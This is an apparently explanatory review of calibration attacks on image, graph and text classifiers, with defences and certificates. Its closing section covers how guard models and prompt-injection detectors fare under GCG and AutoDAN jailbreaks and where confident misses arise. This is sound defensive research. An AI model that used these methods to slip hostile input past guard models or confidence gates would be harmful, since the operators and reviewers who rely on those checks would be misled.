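The gradient-based attacks were weaker than the query-based ones on CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, the gradient-based maximum miscalibration attack raised the ResNet's ECE to 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the query-based version. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the dropped updates, because the steps that change confidence most are also the ones likely to flip the label. On Caltech-101, the two versions had similar effects on the ResNet's ECE, and the gradient-based one raised the ViT's ECE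 more (0.488 compared with 0.415).

In all six gradient-based cases, maximum miscalibration gave a slightly lower ECE than the underconfidence attack, although it is more harmful for a gate. This may be because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within bins. Many right answers kept fairly high confidence under these weaker gradient-based attacks, and a wrong answer that rises into their bin offsets part of their underconfidence.

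### The cost of moving confidence up or down

For a separate test, Obadinma and colleagues selected images on which the model's confidence was within one point of 80% or 90%, then counted the queries needed to move it by ten points. The averages were:

| Model and images | 80%, down | 80%, up | 90%, down | 90%, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 39.4 | 225.6 |
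| ResNet, traffic signs | 9.2 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 98.5 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 8.8 | 55.8 | 20.0 | 883.7 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 149.5 | 323.9 | 264.7 | 700.7 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 16.1 | 140.1 | 31.0 | 235.3 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in every case. Part of the difference comes from softmax. With two classes, going from 80% to 70% narrows the gap between the logits by 0.54, while going from 80% to 90% widens it by 0.81, 1.5 times as much. Starting from 90%, a ten-point rise would need an infinite gap, so the attack can only approach 100%. Even reaching 99% widens the gap by 2.40, about three times the 0.81 change needed to fall to 80%. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, raising confidence took 1.5 and 4.3 times as many queries as lowering it, close to these logit ratios. For the ViT on the same images, it took 6 and 44 times as many, so the ViT's confidence must also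 be harder to raise for some other reason.

Even the attack direction that needs more queries is feasible for many attackers. A limit of a thousand queries per image would not have stopped most of these attacks, but a limit of twenty would have made the overconfidence attack much harder on inputs that start at 90% confidence.

### Detection, transfer and model size

Obadinma and colleagues also tested whether three existing detectors could tell attacked images from unattacked ones. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many dimensions the neighbours of an image's internal features fill. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from those typical of the nearest class, and SpectralDefense looks for unusual frequencies in the image. The table gives the AUROC for detecting attacks on the ResNet with CIFAR-100 images. "Ordinary" refers to the label-changing version.

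| Detector | Square Attack, ordinary | Square, under-confidence | Square, over-confidence | PGD, ordinary | PGD, under-confidence | PGD, over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The calibration attacks are harder to detect, as Obadinma and colleagues conclude, but the gradient-based overconfidence attack is an exception. Every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.89 against it on all three image sets. The query-based overconfidence attack may be hard to detect partly because it barely changes the images. For the ResNet, the median attack took a single query on each image set, presumably because the network was already almost certain of most images and the search could stop at once.

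Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the ResNet's decision did not help either, because they hardly changed under attack. They changed least under the overconfidence attack.

Underconfidence perturbations made for the ViT also worked on the ResNet, though less well. With PGD, they lowered the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.729 and raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.196. Obadinma and colleagues then tried them on an ensemble that averages the two models' probabilities. Mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, yet ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048.

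Those figures show that the attack changed some of the ensemble's predicted labels. ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so the ensemble's accuracy must have been at least 0.89 before the attack and at most 0.69 after it. The attacker had checked that labels stayed the same only on the ViT, so the ensemble's labels were free to change. Obadinma and colleagues are right that the ensemble gave incomplete protection, but unlike a single model, it became less confident as it became less accurate, so a gate has a chance to refuse the new errors. They didn't test how well the overconfidence attack transfers, because the models' confidence had little room to rise.

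Larger models were not consistently better calibrated under attack. Under the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, ECE reached 0.531 for an 18-layer ResNet, 0.606 for a 50-layer ResNet and 0.539 for a 152-layer ResNet. Attacks on larger models usually needed more queries, with the median rising from 36 for the smallest ResNet to 47 for the largest. In another test, models trained on sets with far fewer images in some classes than in others were worse calibrated under attack than models trained on more balanced sets.

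### Twelve defences

All the defences were tested against the query-based form of the maximum-miscalibration attack. Three of them recalibrate a model after training. Temperature scaling is the standard method, and its multi-domain variant picks a temperature for each image by estimating whether the image has been attacked and in which direction. The third, spline calibration, fits a smooth curve that converts confidence into expected accuracy. Two others change the training itself. DCA penalises any difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and SAM searches for weights around which the loss stays low.

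Adversarial Attack against Attackers (AAA) slightly alters the scores the model returns, to mislead attackers who search by querying it. The remaining rows show ordinary adversarial training and two methods that Obadinma and colleagues designed. The table gives ECE after the attack, with the undefended models from the main experiment for comparison.

| Defence | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Caltech-101 | ResNet, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 |
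|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 | 0.542 | 0.272 |
| Splines | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.405 | 0.071 |
| DCA | 0.604 | 0.418 | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.345 |
| SAM | 0.609 | 0.429 | 0.384 | 0.607 | 0.459 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
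| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.519 | 0.229 |
| Calibration-attack adversarial training | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.316 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

For the ViT on traffic signs, compression scaling again did best, ahead of splines at 0.115.

Good calibration before the attack did not protect the models. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.034, but the attack then raised it to 0.643. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) report a similar result in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Prompting methods that improved the calibration of language models' stated confidence did not make it less vulnerable. Splines gave the worst result in the table on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, but nearly the best on Caltech-101 with the ViT.

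AAA did well throughout, but it works by misleading attackers who rely on the returned scores. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the original scores instead. AAA also made the ViT less well calibrated on unattacked images, with an ECE of 0.106 on CIFAR-100 and 0.189 on Caltech-101.

Calibration-attack adversarial training makes an underconfident and an overconfident version of every training image and trains the network on both. It did worse against calibration attacks than ordinary adversarial training in every column of the table, even though it is designed for them. It lost less accuracy, however. The ResNet kept 84.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.0% for ordinary adversarial training and about 88% for no defence. The comparison is uneven because ordinary adversarial training used a budget of 0.1, while the calibration-attack version used 0.05. The calibration-attack version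 was also trained on the gradient-based attacks, which were weak on CIFAR-100.

The last three defences were robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, which Obadinma and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-100. The attacks raised the networks' ECE from 0.137–0.190 to 0.209–0.248. These increases are small, but the networks were already poorly calibrated, and their accuracy was only about 62–69%.

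Compression scaling, the winner by ECE, relies on a simple assumption. A good classifier is usually right and usually confident, so if an attack has made its confidences low, the defence moves them back up. It divides the confidence scale into three or four equal parts and maps each one onto a narrow bin near the top. With three parts, this amounts to

new confidence = 0.8 + 0.2 × old confidence.

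After the scaling, a right answer that the attack pushed down to 0.45 returns to 0.89, and a wrong answer at 0.95 goes to 0.99. The average confidence moves close to the accuracy, and ECE falls. But the scaling keeps the order of the answers by confidence that the attack produced, so the AUROC of confidence does not change, and no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones better than before.

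For the undefended ResNet on CIFAR-100, discarding the lowest-confidence answers would have removed mostly right ones. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that an operator could still use this filter, because they expect wrong answers to start with low confidence and, since raising confidence is slow, to stay below many of the right ones. But they report an ECE of 0.606 and a mean confidence of 0.502 for this model. Because ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, the wrong answers must have had an average confidence of at least about 0.92, and the right ones at most about 0.44.

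None of these twelve methods guarantees a limit on the damage. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2025) look for provable limits.

### Graph neural networks

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to graph neural networks. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as bank accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can influence the answer by adding or removing edges. Suppose a bank's model wrongly labels a fraudster's account "legitimate" with modest confidence. The fraudster may be able to raise that confidence by paying well-trusted accounts, until nobody reviews the case.

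Dang and colleagues' attacker may add or remove only edges that touch the target node. The attacker knows the network's gradients, which makes this a worst-case test. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker can't take small steps as PGD does. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible change would alter the loss, makes the most useful change, and repeats.

A direct copy of the image attack often failed because one edge can flip the label. Dang and colleagues made four changes:

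- A new underconfidence objective measures the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the model's probabilities and an equal split over all classes. With ten classes, a tie at 50% each satisfies the old objective completely, while the new one keeps pushing towards 10% each.
- Before choosing an edge, the attacker estimates the lead that the predicted class would keep. If the lead is 0.20, an edge expected to reduce it by 0.30 would probably flip the label and drops down the ranking. An edge expected to reduce it by 0.12 stays in play.
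- If the label flips anyway, the next step tries to restore it.
- The search keeps several altered graphs at once (beam search), so one bad early choice doesn't end it.

In a comparison of 100 underconfidence attacks, the adapted image attack succeeded 76 times and lowered confidence by 0.285 on average. The new method succeeded every time and lowered it by 0.364. Flipping random edges also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, nearly two-thirds as much as the new method, so these networks' confidence is fragile even against a simple attack.

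Dang and colleagues also state a theorem about class-wise ECE. Ordinary ECE looks only at the winning class. The class-wise version takes each class in turn, compares the probabilities the model gave it with how often it was the true class, and averages the results over all classes. For an ideal overconfidence attack, which gives the predicted class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, the theorem gives

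ECE = [(K − 2) × accuracy + 1] / K.

From this they conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable. The formula can't be right, because for a perfect classifier with 100 classes it gives 0.99, when such a classifier has no calibration error at all. The proof goes wrong where it considers the answers that gave a class zero probability. By the definition, it should count how many of them truly belonged to that class. It counts how many were correct instead. With the right count, each wrong answer contributes twice, once for the class the model chose and once for the class it missed, and the result is

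class-wise ECE = 2 × (1 − accuracy) / K.

The corrected value falls as accuracy rises, and so does ordinary ECE, which is 1 − accuracy. For ten classes and 90% accuracy, the theorem gives 0.82, the corrected formula gives 0.02, and ordinary ECE is 0.10. For the underconfidence attack, the theorem gives accuracy − 1/K, which is correct for ordinary ECE but not for the class-wise version. The conclusion that attacks can cause larger calibration errors in more accurate models therefore holds only for attacks that lower confidence.

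The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Dang and colleagues recalibrated each network before attacking it, using several methods. Vector and matrix scaling extend temperature scaling by adjusting the logits class by class or by mixing them. CaGCN spreads confidence information between connected nodes, and DCGC reweights the edges so that the more informative ones count for more. Each cell below gives ECE without an attack, then under the overconfidence attack, then under the underconfidence attack:

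| Recalibration | Cora | CoraML | PubMed | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 / 0.070 / 0.089 | 0.016 / 0.033 / 0.069 | 0.055 / 0.062 / 0.135 | 0.047 / 0.041 / 0.100 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 / 0.057 / 0.091 | 0.016 / 0.031 / 0.059 | 0.042 / 0.075 / 0.145 | 0.040 / 0.064 / 0.082 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.052 / 0.066 / 0.073 | 0.023 / 0.040 / 0.049 | 0.010 / 0.042 / 0.135 | 0.032 / 0.031 / 0.086 |
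| CaGCN | 0.019 / 0.053 / 0.108 | 0.019 / 0.033 / 0.095 | 0.130 / 0.088 / 0.152 | 0.034 / 0.061 / 0.113 |
| DCGC | 0.047 / 0.041 / 0.028 | 0.018 / 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.055 / 0.045 / 0.065 | 0.054 / 0.039 / 0.058 |

Dang and colleagues call the overconfidence attack consistently effective, but it lowered ECE in 6 of the 20 cases and left it unchanged in one. As with the image classifiers, the attack may still have worked where ECE fell, because it may have raised confidence from below the accuracy to just above it.

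The values for the underconfidence attack are surprisingly small. If an attack lowers mean confidence by 0.36 without changing accuracy, as in the comparison of 100 attacks, the ordinary ECE of a previously well-calibrated network should rise to around 0.3 or higher. The largest value in the table is 0.152. These may be class-wise figures, which are smaller because they are averaged over the classes, and in that case they cannot be compared with the results for images.

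DCGC was the most robust method, and its ECE levelled off as Dang and colleagues allowed more edge changes, up to twice the average number of edges per node. Temperature scaling deteriorated most. DCGC also improved steadily with more calibration data, while temperature and vector scaling stopped improving or got worse. Dang and colleagues recommend methods like DCGC based on these results, but they tested the effects of more edge changes and more calibration data mainly with the underconfidence attack. On Cora, DCGC's ECE was lower under both attacks than without an attack, but differences this small could partly reflect which nodes were in the test set.

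## Training and certifying classifiers against confidence attacks

Obadinma and colleagues judged each defence by the attacks they ran against it, so a better attack might still break any of them. A certificate is a proven limit on the damage any attack within a given budget can do. Existing calibration certificates allow much damage at the budgets common in attack experiments, and they do not protect the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Training methods are meant to resist larger perturbations but come with no proof, and weak tests have made some of them look much better than they are.

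Emde and colleagues consider an operator who monitors a model's calibration as well as its accuracy and may take the model out of service if calibration suddenly worsens. An attacker could then shut the system down without causing any new errors. The researchers tested this on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, using attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255 that left every predicted label unchanged. Lowering the probability of the true class raised ECE from 0.037 to 0.472. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much less affected, and its ECE rose from 0.090 to at most 0.135. The overconfidence attack lowered that network's ECE to 0.009 because the network was underconfident before the attack.

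### How noise limits a change in confidence

The certificates use randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one whose confidence cannot change much when the image changes slightly. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and runs each copy through the network. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label, and its confidence is the network's average probability for that label across the copies.

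An attacker who moves the image by a distance R also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. If the noise is much wider than R, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the averages over them must be similar, however oddly the network treats individual copies. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise, p for the confidence before the attack, and Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

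Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ confidence after the attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

Suppose p is 0.90 and R is 0.25. With σ = 0.25, the confidence can be anywhere between 0.61 and 0.99. With σ = 1, it must stay between 0.85 and 0.94. More noise gives tighter limits, but it also hides detail the network needs, so accuracy falls.

A similar formula certifies the label. If a share p_A of the noisy copies gets the winning label and a share p_B gets the runner-up, no perturbation shorter than

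R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 1, that distance is 1.28. Nobody can average over infinitely many copies, so Emde and colleagues use 100,000 per image and allow for sampling error, at a significance level of 0.001. If the copies disagree too much, the classifier abstains.

R is a distance in the L2 norm. On a CIFAR image, an R of 1 corresponds to a change of about 4.6/255 in each value if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

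### From one image to a whole test set

Emde and colleagues turn these separate limits into a worst case for the whole test set. For the Brier score this is simple. The label cannot change, so the worst the attacker can do is push every right answer down to its lower limit and every wrong answer up to its upper limit. This is ACE's rule again, and it gives an exact formula:

worst Brier score = average of (1 − lower limit)² over right answers and (upper limit)² over wrong ones.

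ECE is harder because gaps between confidence and correctness can cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 answers each have confidence 0.85, 85 of them are right, and each confidence can move between 0.82 and 0.88. Lowering confidence in the right answers and raising it in the wrong ones gives an ECE of only 0.021, because all the answers stay in one bin. Raising confidence in every answer gives 0.03. The attacker therefore has to choose a bin for each answer as well as a confidence, and the best choice for one answer depends on the others.

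Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables (here, the bins) take only whole-number values. They solve it with a numerical method called ADMM, which took minutes and found ECE values up to about 0.2 higher than ordinary gradient ascent did. ADMM isn't guaranteed to find the maximum in a problem like this, so the worst ECE it finds, unlike the Brier bound, may be below the true maximum. They therefore call the result an approximate certificate.

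The earlier example of 100 answers, 60 of them at a confidence of 0.90 and 40 at 0.65, shows how differently the measures respond. With two classes, σ = 1 and R = 0.25, the first group can move between 0.849 and 0.937 and the second between 0.554 and 0.737. Applying ACE's rule gives these worst cases:

| Measure | Before the attack | Worst case within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.193 |
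| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.357 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Error rate at a gate of 0.90 | 10% | 100% |

No confidence score changes by more than ten points, but the gate now accepts only the six wrong answers that started at 0.90. ECE rises so much because right and wrong answers that used to share a bin are now in different bins.

Emde and colleagues certify only the Brier score and ECE. The limits on each answer would also give a worst-case AUROC or error rate at a gate, as they do here. An operator who relies on a gate would learn more from those numbers.

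### How much the certificates allow

The ImageNet tests used 500 images and a smoothed ResNet-50, with R up to 3. At R = 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about double the score without an attack for networks with little noise, and less than 50% higher for networks with more noise.

Emde and colleagues then tried to improve the bounds with adversarial calibration training, which starts from a network that has already had adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. For each batch, it searches for perturbations that make either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE as bad as possible, then updates the network to give the true labels more probability on those perturbed images. The ECE version took about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training.

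For each attack distance, the table gives the best calibration bound on CIFAR-10 among the networks whose certified accuracy is within three points of the highest. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network provably labels correctly under any attack within that distance.

| | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
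| Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| Worst-case ECE, Brier version | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.521 |
| Worst-case ECE, ECE version | 0.101 | 0.272 | 0.422 | 0.471 |
| Worst-case Brier, adversarial training | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.289 | 0.363 |
| Worst-case Brier, Brier version | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.325 |
| Worst-case Brier, ECE version | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.209 | 0.249 |

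The gains are small up to R = 0.20 and substantial above it. Some of the advantage could come from selection, since Emde and colleagues fine-tuned each starting network with 16 settings for each version and picked the best results. But they report that extra fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training could not match the new method. The improvement also appeared on CIFAR-100 and two other sets of small images, but on ImageNet it was only 1 to 2%.

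Even the improved bounds give only weak guarantees. At R = 1, an ECE of 0.471 remains possible, and the network provably labels little more than a third of the images correctly. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may do much less damage, but an operator who wants a guarantee has to plan for them.

Common attack budgets also fall outside the certified range. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, well above the largest R in the table. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, changing every value by only 2/255 gives 3.04. The certificate does not cover attacks beyond its distance, or images on which the label itself could change. It is also an average over a fixed test set, so it does not hold for an attacker who submits only images that the classifier gets wrong.

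That last gap matters because miscalibration is not spread evenly across images. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), cited by Emde and colleagues, reports that a network's predictions tend to be poorly calibrated on images that are easy to attack, even before anyone perturbs them. The paper uses this link to improve calibration during training. The link also means that a low ECE over the whole test set can hide a group of images on which the network is badly calibrated, and which an attacker will find easiest to exploit.

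### Teaching a network to doubt attacked images

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer with high confidence for every perturbation within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that a network cannot sensibly extend this rule to larger perturbations, so an attacker often finds confident errors just outside the budget. They instead train the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. They expect the low confidence to carry over to larger and unfamiliar attacks, which a confidence threshold can then reject.

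In each training batch, half of the images stay unattacked. For the other half, the method searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest possible probability. On an image that the network already gets wrong, this amounts to an overconfidence attack. The network then learns to output a mixture of the true label and an equal split over all classes:

target = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × equal split, where λ = (1 − size of perturbation / budget)^ρ.

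With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a perturbation at a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target probability of 41% for the true class. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target probability is almost exactly 10% for every class.

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem that has only two possible inputs, which have different labels and are separated by the perturbation budget. The first input makes up 30% of cases and the second 70%. Adversarial training trains the network toward both labels at each point, so the lowest error rate it can reach is 30%, by getting the rarer input wrong. Their method trains toward an equal split between the labels at the edge of the budget. This split does not outweigh the true label at either point, so a network can get both right.

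Their evaluation suits a system that refuses low-confidence answers. They set the confidence threshold so that the system refused at most 1% of the unattacked images that the network classified correctly, and measured errors among the answers it accepted. Because an attacker who knows about the threshold would aim for high confidence, they rewrote standard attacks to maximise it. For each type of perturbation budget, they ran seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and scored each image by the most damaging one. They report that the network, though trained only on L-infinity attacks, resisted larger perturbations and attacks in other norms better than adversarially trained networks did, and was more accurate on unattacked images.

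The method protects a gate against confident errors by refusing attacked images, but the network could have labelled many of them correctly. This may make it easier for an attacker to flood human reviewers with unnecessary cases.

### Adversarial training and underconfidence attacks

When Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach, they rely on a theory for two classes. If the true probability of a class is z, ordinary training ideally leads to a prediction of z, while adversarial training leads to

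z − β(2z − 1),

where β is how far an attacker can move the probability. With z = 0.90 and β = 0.10, the network predicts 0.82. It starts further from certainty, so an overconfidence attack has further to go. The derivation assumes that attacker and network reach an equilibrium in training, and Ledda and colleagues offer it as a guide to further research, not as a final theory.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the average range of entropy for 14 adversarially trained networks ran from 0.335 to 0.920 nats, out of a maximum possible entropy of about 2.3. The researchers flagged a fifteenth network's result as unreliable. The network with the narrowest range ranked only 13th of 15 for accuracy under label-changing attacks, and its confidence was about 39 points below its accuracy before any attack. A network with a narrow range can therefore be unsure about almost everything, which makes it of little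 use to a gate.

The underconfidence attack still shifted the calibration error of those 14 networks by 5 to 18 points, and by 8 to 14 points on ImageNet. Defences aimed at underconfidence could therefore help, and two groups have proposed some.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, search for an image that the network labels correctly with as little confidence as possible. They minimise

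loss on the true label + λ × loss on an equal split.

The first term keeps the label right and the second flattens the probabilities. With K classes, the minimum gives the true class a probability of (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ). For ten classes and λ = 5, that is 25%, with 8.3% for each of the other nine. A larger λ lowers the confidence further but also shrinks the true class's lead, so more labels flip by accident. In one example, a perturbation of 0.03 (7.65/255) cut a network's confidence in a correctly labelled Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3%. The defence adds such images to the training set with their true labels. The evidence for this defence is thin, because the preprint's two tables comparing defended and undefended networks contain no numbers.

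Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) introduce two underconfidence attacks in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*. One makes two classes almost equally likely, and the other spreads probability over all classes. They tested six architectures and seven datasets, including medical images, and report that their attack beat the best earlier one in 14 of 15 combinations. Training on these attacks gave the best resistance to underconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10. It also matched or exceeded adversarial training against label-changing attacks, with half as many gradient steps.

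That is a better result than Obadinma and colleagues got from calibration-attack adversarial training, which did worse than ordinary adversarial training. The stronger attacks used in training may explain the difference. But these defences address attacks that make a gate reject correct answers. A network that passes such tests could still be overconfident in its wrong answers.

### When extreme confidence hides a weakness

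A defence can also do well in tests by making attacks hard to find without removing the vulnerable inputs. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They took a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative and divided its logits by a temperature far below 1. This changed none of its answers but raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters individual characters, apparently rose from 20.1% to 65.6%.

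The attack failed because its search could not detect progress. Suppose the logits differ by 4 and the temperature is 0.01. Dividing by the temperature gives a difference of 400, and a computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1. If the attacker finds a change that halves the original difference to 2, the divided difference is 200, and the confidence still rounds to exactly 1. The attacker is halfway to a new label, but the measured confidence has not changed and the gradient is practically zero.

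An attacker who can read the logits can get round this easily. He fits a normal temperature on ordinary labelled reviews, searches for attacks on that rescaled copy, and then uses them on the original network. The table shows accuracy on the film reviews:

| Classifier | No attack | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, temperature reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 20.1% | not needed |
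| Same network, extreme confidence | 89.0% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Danskin adversarial training | 87.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| PGD training without them | 88.2% | 26.1% | not needed |

The third row shows that this can happen by accident. Danskin adversarial training, a published defence, had given promising results on images. Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence to a step that normalises the gradients during training. When they added the same step to PGD training, it produced the same false gain.

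Extremely low confidence can hide weaknesses too. With a very high temperature, the network gave every review a confidence of almost exactly 50%, and accuracy under DeepWordBug appeared to be 32.2%. Fitting a temperature on unattacked reviews barely helped the attacker, but searching for the temperature that made the attack most effective brought accuracy down to 22.0%.

Raina and colleagues did find a real improvement from the opposite adjustment, training at a temperature of 200, which forces the network to push its logits further apart. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 35.2% even after the attacker reset the temperature, compared with 21.1% for the same training at a normal temperature. This gain of 14 points was much smaller than the illusory gain of 45 points.

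The same problem affects tests of confidence attacks, which usually follow gradients. The network that Ledda and colleagues flagged had the narrowest uncertainty range of all, at 0.149, but it may have seemed almost immune mainly because the attack worked poorly on it. Its design is known to obscure gradients, and the best estimate of its accuracy under label-changing attacks came from perturbations made on another network.

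### Detectors and attacks that ignore them

A detector needs an adaptive test for a similar reason. An attack built only to fool the classifier isn't designed to look normal, so catching it proves little about whether the detector would catch an attacker who knows it is there. Stutz and colleagues note that such attackers have already defeated several published detectors. Checking confidence with a second model does not remove the problem. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) concludes that an independent verifier works only until the attacker can reach it too.

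*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) presents an attack detector and reports that it is well calibrated under attack. The detector sorts images into six categories, one for unattacked images and one for each of five kinds of attack, including PGD and adversarial patches. One network looks for visual signs of each kind. A second stage makes ten altered copies of the image, for example by blurring, flipping or compressing it, and measures how much a classifier's labels, probabilities and internal features change. A final network uses five of these measurements to assign a category and an uncertainty score.

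On small ImageNet images, the detector's ECE was 1.8% without an attack and 6.1% under PGD. These figures describe the detector's confidence in the six categories. They don't count the underlying classifier's errors, such as calling a cat a dog with 99% confidence. An ECE of 6.1% therefore does not show that the classifier's own confidence stayed reliable under attack, and it cannot be compared with the ECE figures for image classifiers.

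Boughdiri and colleagues also tested their detector on attacks beyond those used in training. Its AUROC for telling attacked images from unattacked ones was 0.942 for ordinary PGD, 0.865 for PGD combined with rotation and scaling, and between 0.882 and 0.912 for attacks made on other networks, so it can recognise some unfamiliar attacks. But none of the attacks was designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, even though their threat model gives the attacker full access to the classifier.

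Some of the reporting is also hard to reconcile. Boughdiri and colleagues say that the final network learned only from unattacked images, so it is unclear how it could learn to identify five kinds of attack. They also describe the ECE of 4.9% on the combined attack as 2.1 points worse than on known attacks, but the ECEs they report for known attacks are all higher, and so worse, at 5.4% to 6.7%.

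Kalita and Singh's consistency score also relies on how predictions change under blur and compression, and it became a weaker detector once their attacker also aimed for stability. AEGIS uses more signals and might do better. Testing this would require running PGD against the classifier and all three stages at once and counting the confident errors that get through.

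## Guard models, prompt-injection detectors and AI-image detectors

Guard models flag harmful requests and answers in chatbot conversations, prompt-injection detectors look for instructions hidden in text that a language model will read, and AI-image detectors tell generated pictures from photographs. The worst error these classifiers can make is a confident miss, which lets hostile input through as harmless and gives nobody a reason to check it. Attacks on them seldom target confidence, but many of the misses are confident anyway, and ECE often doesn't reveal this.

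### Guard models under jailbreaks

A guard model is usually a language model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Its confidence comes from a softmax over the logits of those two words. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine early guard models on 12 public datasets. All nine could classify a chatbot's responses, and six could also classify users' prompts.

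They then tested the guards on 602 jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a chatbot do something it normally refuses. Some came from GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and others from AutoDAN, which produces more natural text. These methods target the chatbot, so any effect on the guard's confidence is a side effect. The table gives ECE in percent for the six guards that handle both tasks:

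| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary responses | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
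| WildGuard | 14.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| Average | 21.1 | 37.2 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 20.5 |

ECE more than doubled on prompts and fell slightly on responses, but the inputs differ, so this is not strictly a calibration shift. The second column is the closest to a "before" measurement, since it covers 239 harmful requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench, without any jailbreak. The first Llama Guard was already about as badly calibrated on those requests, so the jailbreaks added little error. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were well calibrated on the plain requests and much worse on the jailbreaks.

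A high ECE under jailbreaks can also come from underconfidence. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 points on the jailbreak prompts, but its F1 score (which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were right) was 92.8%, which implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was at most 13.4 points, so at least 21.5 points must come from underconfidence. WildGuard detected most of the jailbreaks but with low confidence, which is much safer than missing them with high confidence.

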